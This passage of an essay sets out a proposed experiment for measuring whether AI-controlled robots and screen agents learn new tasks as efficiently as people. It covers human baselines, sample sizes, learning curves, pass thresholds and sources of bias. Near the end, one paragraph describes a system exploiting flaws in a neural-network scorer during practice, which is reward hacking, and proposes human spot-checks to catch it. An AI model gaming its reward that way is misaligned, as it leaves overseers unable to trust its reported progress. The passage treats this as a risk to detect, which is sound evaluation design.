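6. The system practises with reward feedback, for up to 100 times as long as the bare-handed people needed. If they took half an hour, it gets 50 hours. It learns all 20 tasks in a row, with a single set of weights.
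7. The laboratory tests people and robot from new starting positions. Judges see a photograph of each result, without knowing who or what produced it.
8. The laboratory retests the robot on 20 tasks it could do at the outset, and on the tasks it learned early in the series.

The system doesn't have to be one large neural network. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, argues that a fully general learned model would need enormous amounts of data, and that robots could adapt with much less if developers combined deep learning with classical robotics. A system that combined the two could take part as long as its developers didn't adapt it to each task.

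The staff record every demonstration, correction and reset, and all the time engineers spend on the system. They add up practice time across robots, so ten robots practising for an hour count as ten hours. Suppose a robot practises for ten hours and needs 40 demonstrations of two minutes, 60 corrections of 30 seconds and 300 resets of 20 seconds. That is three and a half hours of human help. A person might spend ten minutes teaching a colleague to tie the box.

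The laboratory should also report how much computing power it used. Noam Brown of OpenAI wants developers to publish the cost, time and number of tokens behind each AI test score, according to 김 (2026) in *오픈AI 노엄 브라운 “지금 AI 평가는 틀렸다”…한국에 던진 경고*.

### Why people should do the task in two ways

Comparing the robot with the bare-handed group shows whether it does the job as well as a person, which an employer would want to know. But if the robot does worse, the comparison doesn't show whether the cause is a poor policy or a gripper too clumsy for string.

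The teleoperators use the same arms, grippers and cameras as the AI system, so comparing the two shows how well the system controls the robot. Suppose a person ties the string in 15 seconds by hand and the AI-controlled robot takes 60. If teleoperators take 20 seconds, the hardware can work faster and the policy is slowing it down. If they take 90, the system already controls the arms better than people can from a distance, though it still takes four times as long as a person working by hand.

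Teleoperation understates what the hardware can do, because operators have to cope with delays and usually can't feel what they touch. Physical Intelligence's trained robot plugged in an Ethernet cable in less than half the time the operators took, so the arms could evidently work faster than the operators had managed.

The two groups also differ in what they have to learn. People tying string by hand have used their hands for decades and only have to learn the knot, while new teleoperators also have to learn the controls. Comparing the AI system with new teleoperators would make its learning look better than it is, so the operators should first practise on other tasks until they stop improving. The ten operators in Physical Intelligence's T-shirt test had plenty of experience, but they got no practice with the arms used in the test.

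### How many attempts are enough

If people succeed 95 percent of the time and the robot 90 percent, the robot fails twice as often. A test with 20 attempts each would probably miss this. The usual formula for the number of attempts needed in each group is

n = [z_α √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. Researchers commonly accept a 5 percent risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, which makes z_α 1.96. They also commonly ask for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, which makes z_β 0.84. For 90 and 95 percent, the two terms in the brackets come to 0.730 and 0.312. Their sum squared is 1.086, and dividing by 0.05² gives about 435 attempts.

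| Success rates to tell apart | Attempts per group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 93 |
| 80% and 90% | 199 |
| 90% and 95% | 435 |
| 98% and 99% | 2,319 |

At two minutes per attempt, 435 attempts take 14.5 hours. Testing the robot on all 20 tasks would take 290 hours, or 12 days of continuous operation. A company that has already collected hundreds of thousands of hours of data could easily do this.

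The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and attempts by the same person aren't. If each person makes m attempts, the number of attempts is worth only

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones, where ρ measures how similar one person's results are to each other. With ρ = 0.1, 435 attempts by 29 people are worth about 181. The same number by 87 people are worth about 311. The laboratory should therefore test many people a few times each.

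The robot has a similar problem, because all of its attempts come from one trained policy. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models on text games, some runs learned a skill and others with the same settings didn't. Repeating the robot's practice from the beginning on at least a few tasks would show how much its results depend on luck.

### The same final score after ten times the practice

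A final test shows how well the robot performs but not how efficiently it learned. The following invented example uses the learning curve

S(n) = 95% × (1 − e^(−n/τ))

where n is the number of practice attempts and τ sets the speed of learning. For the person τ is 10, and for the robot it is 100.

| Practice attempts | Person's success rate | Robot's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 60% | 9% |
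| 30 | 90% | 25% |
| 100 | 95% | 60% |
| 300 | 95% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 95% |

A test after 1,000 attempts would show the robot performing as well as the person, but the robot needed ten times as much practice to reach any given success rate. Researchers can measure this ratio by testing both at intervals and recording how many attempts each needs to first reach, say, 90 percent.

The ratio is easiest to interpret if people and the AI system start from about the same level. If people could tie the box correctly 60 percent of the time on the first try, they would have less left to learn. The tasks could include some with strange mechanisms that people also fail at first. For the other tasks, the laboratory should report the starting success rates next to the ratio.

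### A matching test on screen

After the developers freeze the model, outsiders could write new software for screen tasks, such as a scheduling program with unfamiliar symbols and rules. Each program would have thousands of variants, some for practice and some for the final test, and would automatically check whether the model had succeeded.

The starting success rate should be near zero but vary between programs. The laboratory could include some programs that the model solves once in a hundred attempts, some once in a thousand, and some that it never solves in 10,000. If RL works only on the first two kinds, that would support the view that it needs early successes to build on. The system may invent easier exercises for itself, but if an engineer has to write them, that counts as help.

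Some of the improvement might come from the number of attempts, so a control version of the model should get the same amount of computing without RL. Suppose RL uses 100,000 practice attempts, and each weight update takes twice as much computing as the attempt itself. The control can then make 300,000 attempts with its original weights, or 600 per variant on a final test with 500 variants.

If the original model solves a variant with probability 0.1 percent, it will succeed at least once in 600 attempts about 45 percent of the time. A trained model that succeeds on its first attempt 60 percent of the time has therefore gained an ability that the original can't match with the same amount of computing. If the original probability is 0.5 percent, the original model's success rate over 600 attempts rises to 95 percent, and the same trained model falls short of it. RL would still be useful in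 that case, because the trained model can answer the next 500 variants without further training, but the result wouldn't be evidence of a new ability.

Another control could have fixed weights but retain its earlier attempts in memory, as GPT-6 Astra does within a game of ARC-AGI-3. This would distinguish learning through weight updates from learning through memory within a session. Silver and Sutton count both as RL because they define it as learning to achieve a goal by trial and error, whatever the mechanism. The experimenters should decide beforehand whether success through memory alone would confirm the claim.

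People would learn the same programs on the same screen. The human baseline should include everyone who starts, even those who give up, whereas the baseline in ARC-AGI-3 covers only people who finished the level.

### What would confirm or refute the claim

For each robot task, the system could meet the human standard by passing two tests:

- Its measured success rate is no more than 5 points below that of the bare-handed people.
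- Its median time is no slower than that of the slowest quarter of them, so that it would pass for an ordinary member of the group.

If each group makes 435 independent attempts and people succeed 90 percent of the time, an equally reliable robot would pass the first test about 99 percent of the time. A robot whose true success rate is 10 percentage points lower would pass about 2 percent of the time. This test is better than looking for "no significant difference", because a developer could get that result by running very few attempts.

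The thresholds for the whole experiment might then be:

| What the laboratory measures | Confirms | Weakens | Refutes for this system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that meet the human standard | 18 or more of 20 | 5 to 17 | 4 or fewer |
| Practice and human help, compared with people | Up to 2 times | 2 to 10 times | More than 10 times |
| Average loss on old tasks | Under 5 points | 5 to 20 points | More than 20 points |

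The top row concerns human-level performance. If the system succeeds on 18 of 20 tasks, the 95 percent interval for its success rate on similar tasks is about 70 to 97 percent, so it can probably learn most of them. If it succeeds on 4 of 20, the interval is about 8 to 42 percent, so it can probably learn fewer than half.

The middle row concerns human-level learning. A factor of two seems a reasonable allowance because people learn at different speeds, and the laboratory could replace it with the spread it finds. A factor of ten is much harder to explain by ordinary variation, although it would be a great improvement on the Atari network, which had about 460 times as much practice as the gamer.

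The bottom row shows whether the system keeps its old abilities after learning a new task. If it attempted each of 20 old tasks 30 times before training and 30 times after, the measured loss would be accurate to about 3 or 4 percentage points.

These thresholds are partly a matter of judgment, so the laboratory should publish them before anyone sees the results. One clear success would confirm the claim, which is only that a system *can* learn in this way. A failure would count only against the system and learning method tested. Failures would be stronger evidence against the claim if several companies' systems failed in the same way and more practice stopped helping.

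### What could distort the result

Freezing the model before anyone chooses the tasks prevents deliberate preparation, but the training data may still contain similar tasks. Starting from zero successes helps, but the model could already have learned all the movements for a task without having learned when to use them. A few successes would then bring out the skill very quickly. Using objects built specially for the test would reduce the problem. The laboratory could also compare how quickly the system learns tasks when its training data contains many, few or no similar ones. If it learns quickly only when the data contains very similar tasks, that would weaken the claim that its learning is *general*.

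Per-task engineering can be hard to notice. An engineer who rewords an instruction or moves a camera may not think of it as teaching the robot, but such help can matter as much as it did for π0.7 with the air fryer. The simplest way to prevent it is to have the independent laboratory operate the system without the developers present.

The teleoperators' check in step 4 excludes tasks that the hardware can't do. This is fair to the AI system, but it could hide a serious limitation. If most of the excluded tasks require touch, for example, the robot might pass the test and still lack the dexterity that Brooks considers essential. A robot that can learn 18 of 20 tasks after 60 others were excluded isn't close to replacing human hands. The laboratory should therefore report how many tasks it excluded, and why.

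Companies may also report only their best results. If developers enter 20 weak systems that each have a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. Every entry should therefore be public from the start, even if the company later withdraws it. The tasks can be used only once, since later models may have trained on videos of them.

Using a neural network to score the system's practice is another risk, especially given Karpathy's example. In experiments that do this, people should also score a random sample of the attempts throughout training. If the network's scores keep rising and the human scores don't, the system has started to exploit flaws in the network's scoring. The final test should always use human judges or a simple physical measurement.

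### Existing tests that come close

Several existing tests contain part of this design:

| Test | Outsiders choose the tasks | System practises with reward | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboArena | Yes | No | No |
| Humanoid Olympics | Yes, but developers prepare for known tasks | Not required | No |
| *π0.7*, folding with unfamiliar arms | No | No | Teleoperation, without practice |
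| *EXPO-FT* | No | Yes | No |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | Within the session only | Yes, by number of actions |

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest, but it doesn't test practice that changes a model's weights, or anything physical.

A small version for robots would be fairly easy to run. RoboArena's evaluators could pick ten short tasks, run the published EXPO-FT code on each without adjusting it, and time a few dozen people learning the same tasks. The robot would probably need demonstrations to get started, so this version couldn't show whether reward alone can teach a new skill. But it would be the first measurement of how much practice a robot needs relative to a person on tasks that the robot's developers hadn't chosen.
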